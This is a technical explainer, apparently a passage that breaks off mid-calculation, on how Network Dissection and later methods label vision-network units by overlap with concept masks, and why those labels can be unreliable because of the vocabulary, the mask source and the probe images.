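# How reliable are concept labels given to vision-network units by segmentation overlap?

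## How a unit in a vision network gets a concept label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced a procedure for naming the internal parts of an image-processing neural network in *Network Dissection* (2017). The procedure compares the regions of an image where a part is strongly active with the regions that people have marked as tree, wheel, brick or red. The part gets the name of the concept whose regions best overlap its active regions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) credits Network Dissection with pioneering the matching of neurons to concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keep its overlap score but use a segmentation model (a network that assigns a concept to every pixel) to mark the regions.

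### Units and their activation maps

Bau and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. In each layer, a set of small filters slides over the previous layer's output. Each filter computes a number at every position, which is high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. One filter's numbers across an image form a grid called the activation map. Researchers call a filter a unit when they treat it as something that might have its own meaning. They also call it a channel or a neuron.

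AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5. For an input of 227 by 227 pixels, each unit produces a map of 13 by 13 values, so each value corresponds to a patch roughly 17 pixels wide. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any function that turns an input into a single number, including a weighted mixture of neurons. Overlap labelling also requires the location of the unit's activity in the image. Some newer methods don't use the location. *LINE* (2026), for example, pools each map into one number per image before searching for a name.

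Training adjusts a vision network's filters to improve its final answers, without specifying what each unit should respond to, so someone has to find that out afterwards. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network only to classify scenes and found that some of its units responded to particular objects, even though the training used no object labels. Human raters identified what each unit responded to by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, point out that this kind of inspection does not scale to networks such as ResNet, whose larger versions have about two thousand units in the last convolutional layer alone. Their method, Network Dissection, automates the inspection.

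Researchers have used unit labels to explain predictions and to choose units to switch on or off. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, used them to explain single predictions. For a photograph that their classifier assigned to "gardening", the units that contributed most were labelled plant, grass, person, flower and pot. The classifier mistook another gardening picture for one of cutting vegetables, and they traced the error to a "table" unit that was active on the ground. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, switched labelled units off in a classifier to see which scenes it could no longer recognise, and switched labelled units on in an image generator to add doors to buildings.

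An explanation built from labels depends on the labels being accurate. If the "table" unit responds to any flat brown surface, the account of the gardening mistake is wrong too. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which a chest X-ray model appears to base its prediction of pneumonia on a unit for lung opacity, but the unit actually responds to hospital-specific markings.

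### The 2017 procedure

The procedure needs a probe dataset, which is a set of images to show the network, and concept masks that mark which pixels belong to each concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), it holds 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most masks mark the concept pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover whole images.

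Every image goes through the finished network once, with no further training, and the program collects the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$ for each image $x$. All the values of one unit, over all positions in all images, form the distribution of its activations $a_k$. The activation threshold $T_k$ is the level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of those positions:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large outputs has no advantage over one with small outputs. A conv5 unit in AlexNet produces 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million over Broden, and only some 53,000 of them pass. That is less than one grid cell per image on average, so a unit that exceeds its threshold in several cells of one image must stay below it in others.

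Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the concept masks. Each pixel of the enlarged map $S_k(x)$ is an average of the four nearest grid values, weighted toward the nearer ones. The activation mask $M_k(x)$ is one wherever $S_k(x)$ is at or above $T_k$ and zero elsewhere. Enlargement cannot add detail missing from a 13-by-13 grid, so even a unit that responds perfectly to lamps will have an activation mask closer to a smooth blob than to the outline of a lamp.

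With both masks at the same size, the program scores the unit against every concept in the vocabulary. Where $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote pixel counts. The numerator is the number of pixels that the unit and the concept share, and the denominator is the number in either. A score of 1 means that the two masks are identical, and 0 means that they do not overlap. The program sums over images before it divides, so a picture with a large region of sky affects the score for "sky" more than a picture with a small one. The sums also skip images that have no label of the concept's category. Annotators marked textures on only some of the images, and without this rule, a texture unit's activations on images that nobody had checked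 for textures would lower its score.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, a disputed cut-off, the unit counts as a detector of the concept. A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the one with the highest IoU. The results file from the code of Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) has a field for the best concept in each category but does not record runners-up from the same category.

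IoU scores tend to be low even for good matches. On the method's project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show selected units for house, dog, train, plant and airplane, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. The 2020 version by Bau, Zhu and colleagues follows the same steps but uses a looser threshold (the top 1% of positions) and masks from a segmentation model.

To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. They used this count to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. If they didn't, the label of a single unit would mean little. They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, by rotating the space in which each unit is one axis. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it exactly,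 but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated versions of the same network, and reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy respectively. Single units therefore match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do, which is a good reason to look for labels unit by unit, though it is not evidence that any particular label is right.

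### An example with two concepts

Suppose a unit has 200 active pixels in the whole probe dataset. The concept "tree" covers 1,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 100 of them. "Grass" covers 400 pixels, and the unit is active on 60 of them. No pixel is both tree and grass, so the remaining 40 active pixels are neither.

For "tree", the union is 200 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, and the IoU is 100/1,100, or 0.091. For "grass", the union is 200 + 400 − 60 = 540 pixels, and the IoU is 60/540, or 0.111. Both pass the cut-off of 0.04. The unit is labelled a grass detector because "grass" has the higher IoU, although half of the unit's active pixels are tree and only 30% are grass.

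*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) defines two simpler ratios that help explain an IoU score. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's active pixels that lie inside the concept mask, and detection accuracy is the share of the concept's pixels that the activation mask covers. Both have the same numerator as the IoU and differ only in the denominator.

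| Concept | Pixels in concept mask | Shared with the unit | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1,000 | 100 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | 0.091 |
| Grass | 400 | 60 | 60/200 = 0.30 | 60/400 = 0.15 | 0.111 |

"Tree" wins on activation coverage and "grass" on detection accuracy. The IoU combines the two ratios. Dividing the union by the intersection gives

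$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{activation coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{detection accuracy}} - 1$$

which comes to 2 + 10 − 1 = 11 for "tree" and 3.33 + 6.67 − 1 = 9 for "grass". The smaller of the two ratios has the larger reciprocal and so dominates the sum. Here that is detection accuracy for both concepts, and "tree" loses because 900 tree pixels lie outside the activation mask. Whether that should count against "tree" depends on what the label is for. Someone who sees the unit active and wants to know what is probably there should prefer "tree". Someone who wants to find as much as possible of some concept by watching this one unit should prefer "grass", though 15% is not much of a find.

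Researchers also call the two ratios precision and recall, but they don't agree on which is which. The same three researchers call activation coverage "recall" in Oikarinen et al. and "precision" in Yan et al.

The invented unit probably fits its label better than a typical real unit does. La Rosa and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the last layer of ResNet18, a small ResNet, using the annotated scenes of the ADE20K dataset as probe images. The labels had an average IoU of 0.05, an average activation coverage of 0.14 and an average detection accuracy of 0.15. On average, about 86% of a unit's active pixels lay outside the concept it was named after. Activation coverage varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so some labels fit far better than this and many fit worse.

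### Four meanings of "reliable"

Whether the label "grass" is reliable has at least four answers, because people want different things from a label.

A concept label should, most obviously, be correct, meaning that it describes what the unit responds to. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a good description should tell a reader which inputs cause high activation and which do not. A label can fail because the unit is active where the concept is absent or inactive where it is present. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that earlier work had called object detectors. They found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates when the units had to classify whole images. That task is harder than overlapping with a region, but it is close to what the word "detector" implies. Yan and colleagues call correctness "faithfulness"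 and derive guarantees that bound how far a score on the probe dataset can be from the true score. These guarantees would not fix the label in the example, because "grass" has the higher IoU and would still have it with unlimited data drawn in the same proportions.

A label should also stay the same when the procedure is repeated with other images or a slightly different implementation. Yan and colleagues use "stability" only for consistency across probe datasets. CSAILVision warns that *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, gives slightly different results because it enlarges the activation maps in another way. In the example, if 20 of the 40 active pixels that lie on neither concept moved onto trees, a tenth of the unit's active area, "tree" would score 120/1,080, or 0.111, and tie with "grass". Repeatability does not make a label correct, because a procedure can return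 the same misleading label every time.

A label can also be judged on completeness, meaning whether it leaves out anything important. "Grass" correctly describes 60 active pixels but omits the 100 on trees. It also omits the unit's weaker activations, because the activation threshold removes 99.5% of positions before any comparison starts. La Rosa and colleagues argue that labels based only on the highest activations give a partial view of a unit, and that a layer that looks uninterpretable at its highest activations may be interpretable at lower ones.

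Many studies count labels to compare networks, which requires the labels and scores to mean the same thing in each network. In 2017, Bau and colleagues claimed this for the IoU, calling it an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. The claim is most plausible when the networks share probe images, concept vocabulary and thresholds, as they largely did in that paper. It needs more argument when Bau, Zhu and colleagues report that an image classifier and an image generator both contain units for "tree". They scored the classifier's units on photographs it received and the generator's units on pictures it had produced, so the two labels come from different images. The classifier also computes its activity from an existing image, whereas the generator computes its activity before the image exists.

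## The list of concepts and the source of the masks

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues concede that a unit scores poorly when it matches a concept that people would recognise but that Broden lacks, and they planned a larger vocabulary for later versions of the dataset. A unit that scores poorly gets no label. It is more troublesome when a unit tuned to something unlisted overlaps a listed concept enough to pass the IoU cut-off, because the unit then gets that concept's name and the output doesn't show that it is tuned to something else.

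### Near misses

A unit needs little overlap with a concept to get its label, because the IoU cut-off is only 0.04. Suppose a unit's activation mask exactly covers the police cars in the probe dataset, and the vocabulary contains "car" but not "police car". The intersection is all the police-car pixels and the union is all the car pixels, so the IoU for "car" is the share of car pixels that belong to police cars. If that share is 5%, the unit is labelled a car detector with an IoU of 0.05. If it is 3%, the unit falls below the cut-off and gets no label, even though it detects police cars perfectly.

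A label can also score well when the unit's true concept is broader than any listed one. If a unit responds to all four-legged animals, and horses make up 30% of those animals' pixels, "horse" gets an IoU of 0.30. That is very high for this method, but the label leaves out 70% of what the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on jets and on white ellipsoids. Every Broden class corresponds to an English word, so "white ellipsoid" could not be a label. They also compare the method's labels with descriptions people wrote. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, the method returned "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Both phrases fit the highlighted patches, but only a unit for horizontal lines should also be active on blinds and staircases.

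### How Broden merges its labels

Several decisions shaped Broden's vocabulary. Its images come from ADE20K (scenes, objects and parts), Pascal-Context (objects), Pascal-Part (parts), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. These sources use different words for the same things, so Zhou and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym. They excluded 29 synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", that were so general they would have merged unrelated things. They also ignored words of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten samples. A program assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names.

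One pixel can carry several labels. Broden labels a pixel from Pascal-Part's "left front cat leg" as "cat", "leg" and a colour, perhaps "black". A unit that responds only to the front legs of cats is therefore scored against "cat", most of which lies outside its activation mask, and "leg", which includes the legs of other animals. By the arithmetic above, its IoU with "leg" cannot exceed the share of "leg" pixels that are front legs of cats.

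A minimum of ten samples is low. Scene classes have 38 samples on average, compared with 491 for objects and 59,250 for colours, so a few unusual photographs can shift a scene's score much more than a colour's.

The rule that a concept's IoU counts only images annotated for its category has two side effects. The first arises when an image is only partly annotated. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), who later used Broden to train a segmentation model, note in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* that annotators marked only some of the material regions in OpenSurfaces images. If a unit for wood is active on an unmarked wooden table in such an image, its IoU falls even though the activation is correct, because the whole image counts as annotated for materials.

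The other side effect is that concepts from different categories are scored on different images. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, raters wrote "windows" and the method chose the texture "chequered". The score for "window" counts the unit's activity on all images annotated for objects. The score for "chequered" counts only its activity on images with a texture label, so activity on the windows of a street scene does not lower the score. The method then compares the two scores as if they measured the same thing. This may not be why the method chose "chequered" for this unit, but it gives textures an advantage over objects when a unit responds to a pattern that both contain.

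### A vocabulary of fourteen

The limits of a concept list are easiest to see when the list is very short. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied Network Dissection to networks trained on chest X-rays. Broden is useless for this, so the paper combined two medical datasets. One has bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around a finding) for eight pathologies. The other has outlines of pathologies, lung components such as the right lung, and medical apparatus. Together they supply 14 concepts.

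A rectangle is a crude concept mask. An oval opacity that touches all four sides of its box fills about 79% of it, so a unit that traced the opacity perfectly would score only 0.79. A thin diagonal streak fills far less of its box, so a unit that traced it perfectly would score even lower. A unit that responds to healthy tissue beside the opacity scores higher than it should when that tissue lies inside the box.

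Khakzar and colleagues kept the 2017 method's cut-off of 0.04, but it is a more lenient test in their X-ray study because they count pixels only in images that contain the concept. The 2017 method counts pixels in every image annotated for the concept's category. Suppose the boxes for pneumonia cover 800 pixels, and a unit is active on 300 pixels of those X-rays, 100 of them inside the boxes. The union is 300 + 800 − 100 = 1,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.10. If the unit is also active on 2,000 pixels of X-rays without pneumonia, its IoU stays at 0.10. Under the 2017 method, the union would grow to 3,000 pixels, the IoU would fall to 0.033, and the unit would lose its label.

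Khakzar and colleagues mainly compare two networks trained on the same pathology labels. The network whose training loss gave extra weight to rare pathologies had 100 detectors and the other had 65, although the weighting did not improve classification scores. They say they are interested in the comparison between models because the cut-off affects the absolute number of detectors. The comparison suggests that the weighting changed what the units respond to. It is weaker evidence about any single unit, because the 100 detectors share at most 14 names, an average of at least seven units per name. Some of those units may respond to finer distinctions that a radiologist would care about, and others to something the list of concepts omits.

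A unit that responded to hospital-specific markings, as in the hypothetical case from Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, would get no label or, if the markings happened to lie near a finding, the name of a disease. Neither result would reveal that the unit was responding to the markings. Khakzar and colleagues write that more annotations could help to recognise other important concepts. But medical annotation takes expert time, which is one reason to want a model to draw the masks.

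### The segmentation model in the MIT studies

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) moved the method from classifiers to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, layer by layer, into an image that resembles its training photographs. Its units have activation maps like those of a classifier, and the researchers compare each map with the objects in the generated image.

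Nobody has annotated that picture, because it did not exist until the generator made it. The generator cannot use Broden's photographs instead, since it takes random numbers as input, not images. A second network could be trained to find the numbers that would reproduce a given photograph, but Bau and colleagues point out that this adds complexity and errors of its own. People could outline by hand the objects in the 1,000 generated pictures that the study used to measure its example IoUs, though this would be laborious. But every new generator produces new pictures, and the study tests generators for kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms, churches and more, at several layers and stages of training. A segmentation model is the only practical choice because it can mark any number of pictures.

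Bau and colleagues used the model of Xiao and colleagues, and used it again in the 2020 study for both the generator and the classifier. They could have used existing annotated photographs for the classifier, but the model let them probe it with held-out photographs from Places365, the scene collection used to train the classifier. Those photographs have scene labels but no outlines.

The segmentation model's vocabulary suggests that it was trained on more than ADE20K, the dataset both studies name. Xiao and colleagues trained their general model on Broden+, a cleaned version of Broden with 57,095 images, of which 22,210 come from ADE20K. Broden+ has 335 object classes, the same number that the 2020 study reports, and its material labels come from OpenSurfaces. The model used to replace Broden's annotations had therefore very probably been trained on most of them.

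Xiao and colleagues removed more concepts during cleaning. They kept an object class only if it appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels, and a part only if it appeared in at least 20 images. They merged stone with concrete and clear plastic with opaque plastic, and deleted conceptually inconsistent objects and parts by hand.

| Category | Classes in Broden | Classes in Broden+ |
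|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 |
| Object | 584 | 335 |
| Part | 234 | 152 |
| Material | 32 | 26 |
| Texture | 47 | 47 |
| Colour | 11 | none |

The Broden column adds up to more than its total of 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

Bau and colleagues enlarged the list again by adding four "parts" for each object class: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each instance. This brought back, in another form, the positional words that Broden had dropped. The 2018 study lists 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, not counting the halves. The 2020 study lists 1,825 concepts, including 1,452 parts. Four halves for each of 335 objects would account for 1,340 of those parts, leaving only about 112 with names of their own.

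In the last convolutional layer of the classifier, which has 512 units, Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In the fifth layer of the kitchen generator, also with 512 units, they report 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. They add that many units share a concept such as "oven", so these figures, like the classifier's, may count concepts rather than units. They remark that the generator, unlike the classifier, matches more parts than whole objects. With this vocabulary, however, a "part" may be an oven door or simply the lower half of an oven. A unit whose activity sits slightly low on the oven would be labelled as the lower half, whereas with Broden's vocabulary it would have been labelled as an oven unit.

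### How the model's errors reach the labels

Bau and colleagues report that the segmentation model's mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for their parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over classes, so a rare class that the model nearly always misses counts as much as "sky". A model with a low mean IoU can still label most pixels correctly. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, an older segmentation model with a mean IoU of 29.4% labeled 71.3% of pixels correctly. The masks are therefore more accurate than the 23.4% average for common objects and less accurate for rare ones.

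If a unit's activation mask were identical to the outlines people would draw for a concept, its IoU with the model's masks would equal the model's own IoU for that concept. A unit that made the same mistakes as the model could score higher than this perfect unit. This is a real possibility when the unit's network and the model learned from similar photographs, and one cannot detect it from the score alone.

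Few units come near such a ceiling, so the more common problem is probably that the wrong concept gets the highest IoU. If the segmentation model tends to mark sofas as a similar class, a sofa unit will tend to get that class's label. Bau and colleagues had people describe the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and in 104 cases it chose the same word as the people. Most of the other labels were closely related, such as "ottoman" where people had written "sofa", or "curtain" for "window". The words alone don't show whether the segmentation model was wrong or the people used words loosely.

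The remaining 47 units had a clear meaning for people but no confident label. Some of them represented concepts missing from the segmentation model's list. One unit consistently responded to white bands at the top and bottom of the picture, like the borders around a widescreen film. The generator had presumably learned them from training photographs with such borders. The segmentation model has no class for these bands, so the unit looks uninterpretable despite its unusually simple meaning. Bau and colleagues expected future segmentation models with more concepts to fix cases like this.

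Generated pictures add a source of error that photographs do not, because a segmentation model is reliable, if at all, on images like those it was trained on, and a weak generator produces distorted ones. Bau and colleagues found units labelled "sky", "ground" and "building" in an older GAN trained on bedrooms. The bedrooms had no sky, but the segmentation model had mislabelled the distorted pictures.

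Their remedy filters units by how realistic the pictures that activate them are. For each unit, they generate 200,000 pictures, take the 10,000 with the highest activation, and compare their statistics with those of 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which grows as the pictures become less realistic. Leaving out units with a distance of 55 or more removed spurious labels such as "sky". The filter discards doubtful units without showing what they respond to, and the right limit depends on the kind of picture. It also misses pictures that look realistic overall but contain one odd object that the model mislabels.

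Only some of the follow-up tests in these studies check the masks. Bau and colleagues labelled a classifier unit "airplane" from the segmentation model's masks, with an IoU of 9.0%. They then used the unit's peak activation to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Because people labelled ImageNet, this result is independent evidence for the unit's label. In a similar test, a "window" unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture contained a large window. But a segmentation algorithm decided which pictures had large windows, so any type of window it misses would be left out of both the labelling and the test.

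### Masks for any word

A segmentation model with a fixed list moves the vocabulary problem from the annotators to the model's training data. Open-vocabulary segmentation models loosen the list itself. They build on networks that represent text and images in a common space, so a user can type a word and get a mask for it, even if the word was not a class in the model's training. (Yan and colleagues also list later labelling methods that use CLIP, one such text-and-image network, directly.)

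La Rosa and Gilpin build a labelling procedure on these models. The user first lists the concepts in subsets by level of detail, such as bird species in one and bird parts in another. The segmentation model then processes the probe images once per subset and assigns every pixel the most likely concept from that subset. Finally, a program searches for the label with the highest IoU. A label can combine up to three concepts, as in "cat or dog, and not car". The program labels five ranges of a unit's activation separately, from lowest to highest, whereas the original method labels only the highest activations.

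They first tested whether replacing human masks with model masks made anything worse. Using ADE20K photographs, they labelled 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on scenes twice, once with the human masks and once with masks from a model called CAT-Seg. Both runs used the same list of concepts.

| Activation range | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
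| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are weaker evidence than La Rosa and Gilpin suggest when they conclude that there is no significant loss of quality. Each IoU measures the fit between a unit and the masks that produced its label, so 0.079 means that the units fit CAT-Seg's masks about as well as they fit the human masks, sometimes under different labels. That could be true even if CAT-Seg were often wrong. The agreement in the last column is more informative. It is lowest in the highest range, which matters most because it is closest to what the original method uses. There, the two sources of masks agree on little more than half of the concepts.

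Many of the disagreements are mild, such as a unit labeled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with CAT-Seg's. Others are errors, as when CAT-Seg marks vertical tanks as arcade machines. To sort the disagreements, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and counted how often the conflicting concepts occur in the same images. For 12% of the concepts, the labels differed in level of detail, as with "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% conflicted with a concept that appeared in more than half of the same images. For 19%, the two concepts seldom or never appeared together. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the last two groups to the limits of the concept list, which they say kept both sources of masks from capturing what the unit responds to. This explanation is plausible for units that respond to patterns, which the list lacks, but the figures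 would be much the same if CAT-Seg had mislabeled the objects.

### When the user writes the list

The case for open-vocabulary masks is stronger where no suitable annotation exists. La Rosa and Gilpin compared three ways to label 2,048 units of a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart using the CUB dataset.

Human masks were available only for images outside the bird network's dataset, CUB, so the first option was to probe the network with ADE20K's scenes. This produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", although the network's task involves neither. The second option used Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday classes from the COCO dataset. Nearly every unit got the label "bird" or "animal". In the highest activation range, these labels covered 67% of the active pixels, but the units were active on only 3% of the labelled area. "Bird"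 is a correct label for such a unit but gives almost no information about it, since every image in CUB shows a bird. CAT-Seg, given a list of species, colours, shapes and parts, produced masks that gave labels with a mean IoU of 0.077 in that range, compared with 0.029 for Mask2Former and 0.052 for the ADE20K scenes.

They also had 100 online participants rate the labels from 1 to 5. On relevance to the bird task, the open-vocabulary labels averaged 4.30, Mask2Former's 2.59 and the ADE20K labels 1.51. This advantage comes largely from the list, because when every available concept is about birds, almost any label will look relevant to bird classification, including a wrong one. Participants also rated alignment, or whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, which is closer to a test of correctness. On alignment, the open-vocabulary labels scored 3.32 and Mask2Former's 3.83.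 La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably reply that raters are reluctant to mark down "bird" in a picture of a bird. Still, the study does not show that the more specific labels are more often right.

The user can also revise the list after seeing the results. One unit in the scene network was labeled with "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093, but its active regions looked like shop windows, a concept missing from ADE20K's list. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words and generated new masks. The resulting label included those words and had a higher IoU. They argue that the label stays faithful because the user changes only the list, and the search won't select a new word that fits badly.

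Comparing IoU scores gives some protection against a wrong label, but only to a limited extent. If the old masks stay the same, adding words to the list can't lower the best IoU, because the search can still return the old label. A rise after several attempts is therefore weak evidence that the last word tried is the right one. Expectations also affect which words are tried first, since a user who expects shop windows will try "shop window" before "reflective glass". Testing the refined label on images not used to refine it would help.

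Adding a word also changes the existing masks. CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to some concept in the subset, so a new word takes pixels from the others and can shift uncertain predictions throughout the subset. La Rosa and Gilpin call this a cascade effect. It changed their labels little, apart from the concepts that follow "not", but they expect larger shifts when the new words matter more.

The forced choice also causes trouble on short lists, because the model names an object even when nothing on the list matches it. Adding "background" or "other" helps only if the model learned to use such a class. La Rosa and Gilpin's results on Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object classes, suggest how large the effect can be. For a sample of 50 units, human masks gave a mean IoU of 0.077 in the highest range. The five open-vocabulary models, restricted to the same 20 classes, gave between 0.051 and 0.058,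 while Mask2Former kept its own longer list and reached 0.084. Most of the open-vocabulary models beat Mask2Former on ADE20K in the same range, so their lower scores on Pascal VOC probably came from having to label everything in the picture with one of 20 names.

Using a very long list of concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Memory limits how many concepts a model can handle at once, and when a subset contains two names for the same thing, such as "animal" and "cat", which one the model chooses depends on its training. Abstract concepts remain difficult however long the list is. Many of these models learned from phrases like "a photo of a cat", which suit objects better than stripes or grids. The new method is therefore weakest on patterns, where Broden's labels for "horizontal lines" and "chequered" were already in doubt.

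The choice of segmentation model mattered more on the birds than with ADE20K as the probe dataset. In the highest range, the five models' mean IoUs ran from 0.064 to 0.082 on ADE20K and from 0.042 to 0.077 on the birds. CAT-Seg scored highest, but La Rosa and Gilpin had used it to refine the list of bird concepts, so the comparison favours it. OpenSeeD scored lowest on both datasets, though on ADE20K it was almost level with Mask2Former in the highest range (0.064 and 0.065). These two models learned from the same dataset and have the same underlying network, so they are likely to make the same errors, and their agreement offers less reassurance.

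Without a model's masks, units in the bird network would realistically get labels like "bird" or "pool table", so the wider coverage is worth depending on the model. The case for giving up human masks is much weaker for a scene network, because ADE20K already provides them. Still, running both takes little extra work. Getting the same label from human and model masks is modest evidence that the label is reliable, and where the labels differ, someone should look at the images before using either one.

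## The images used to probe the unit

Even with accurate masks and a suitable concept vocabulary, the choice of images affects the IoU, because some concepts are common in a probe dataset, some are rare and some never appear. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that researchers have mostly used whichever images already had concept masks.

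### The same units labelled twice

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained to classify Places365 scenes, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal. These parts of Broden contain 19,733 and 10,103 images, respectively. The network and the labelling code were the same in both runs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 123 units in the layer they examined passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both ADE20K and Pascal, and that 60 of these received very different labels from the two datasets. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171).

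The count is higher in the 2023 supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, which lists all 123 pairs of labels and classifies 69 as radically different. Neither document explains the discrepancy, but it doesn't matter much because both figures are close to half. Of the remaining 54 units, 24 have the same word for both labels, and 30 have related words, such as "sea" and "water" or "person" and "hair".

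Any such count involves judgement. The supplement treats "car" and "bus" as radically different, and also "sea" and "boat", but it treats "runway" and "airplane" as similar. A more lenient reader would judge some of the pairs it calls different to be similar. But many others, such as "bathtub" and "cat" or "tent" and "bus", have no obvious connection.

The comparison also leaves out every unit that passed the cut-off with only one dataset. Such a unit has a label in one run and none in the other, which is also a disagreement, so half probably underestimates how often the choice of dataset matters.

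Seven of the 123 units get the label "pool table" when probed with ADE20K. With Pascal, the same seven units get seven different labels: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV monitor. Someone who saw only the ADE20K results would conclude that the network has at least seven units for pool tables.

The supplement also gives the score of each label on the other dataset, for all 69 units with radically different labels. These are six of them:

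| Unit | ADE20K label | Its IoU on ADE20K | Its IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | Its IoU on Pascal | Its IoU on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.279 | 0.000 |
| 260 | flower | 0.082 | 0.064 | food | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| 341 | sea | 0.153 | 0.000 | boat | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.079 | 0.064 |
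| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.000 |

Neither dataset consistently gives the better-fitting label. The Pascal label scores higher for 39 of the 69 units, and the ADE20K label for the other 30. A higher score is weak evidence that a label is right, because the score depends on how common the concept is in that dataset.

### Common and rare concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. The gap is much smaller in their other example, chairs, which appear in 16.7% of ADE20K's images and 13.5% of Pascal's. They add in the supplement that the same kind of scene looks different in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, whereas ADE20K's usually show the whole room.

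The frequency of a concept has a large effect on its IoU because the activation threshold makes a unit active at 0.5% of positions in any dataset, whatever the dataset contains. Suppose a unit is active on a third of all dog pixels, and a dog fills a tenth of every picture it appears in. Dogs then cover 1.2% of Pascal's pixels. The unit is active on 0.4% of all pixels that are dog and on another 0.1% that are not, which gives an IoU of

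$$\frac{0.4}{0.5 + 1.2 - 0.4} = 0.31$$

In ADE20K, dogs cover only 0.05% of the pixels, and a third of that is about 0.017%. The IoU becomes

$$\frac{0.017}{0.5 + 0.05 - 0.017} = 0.03$$

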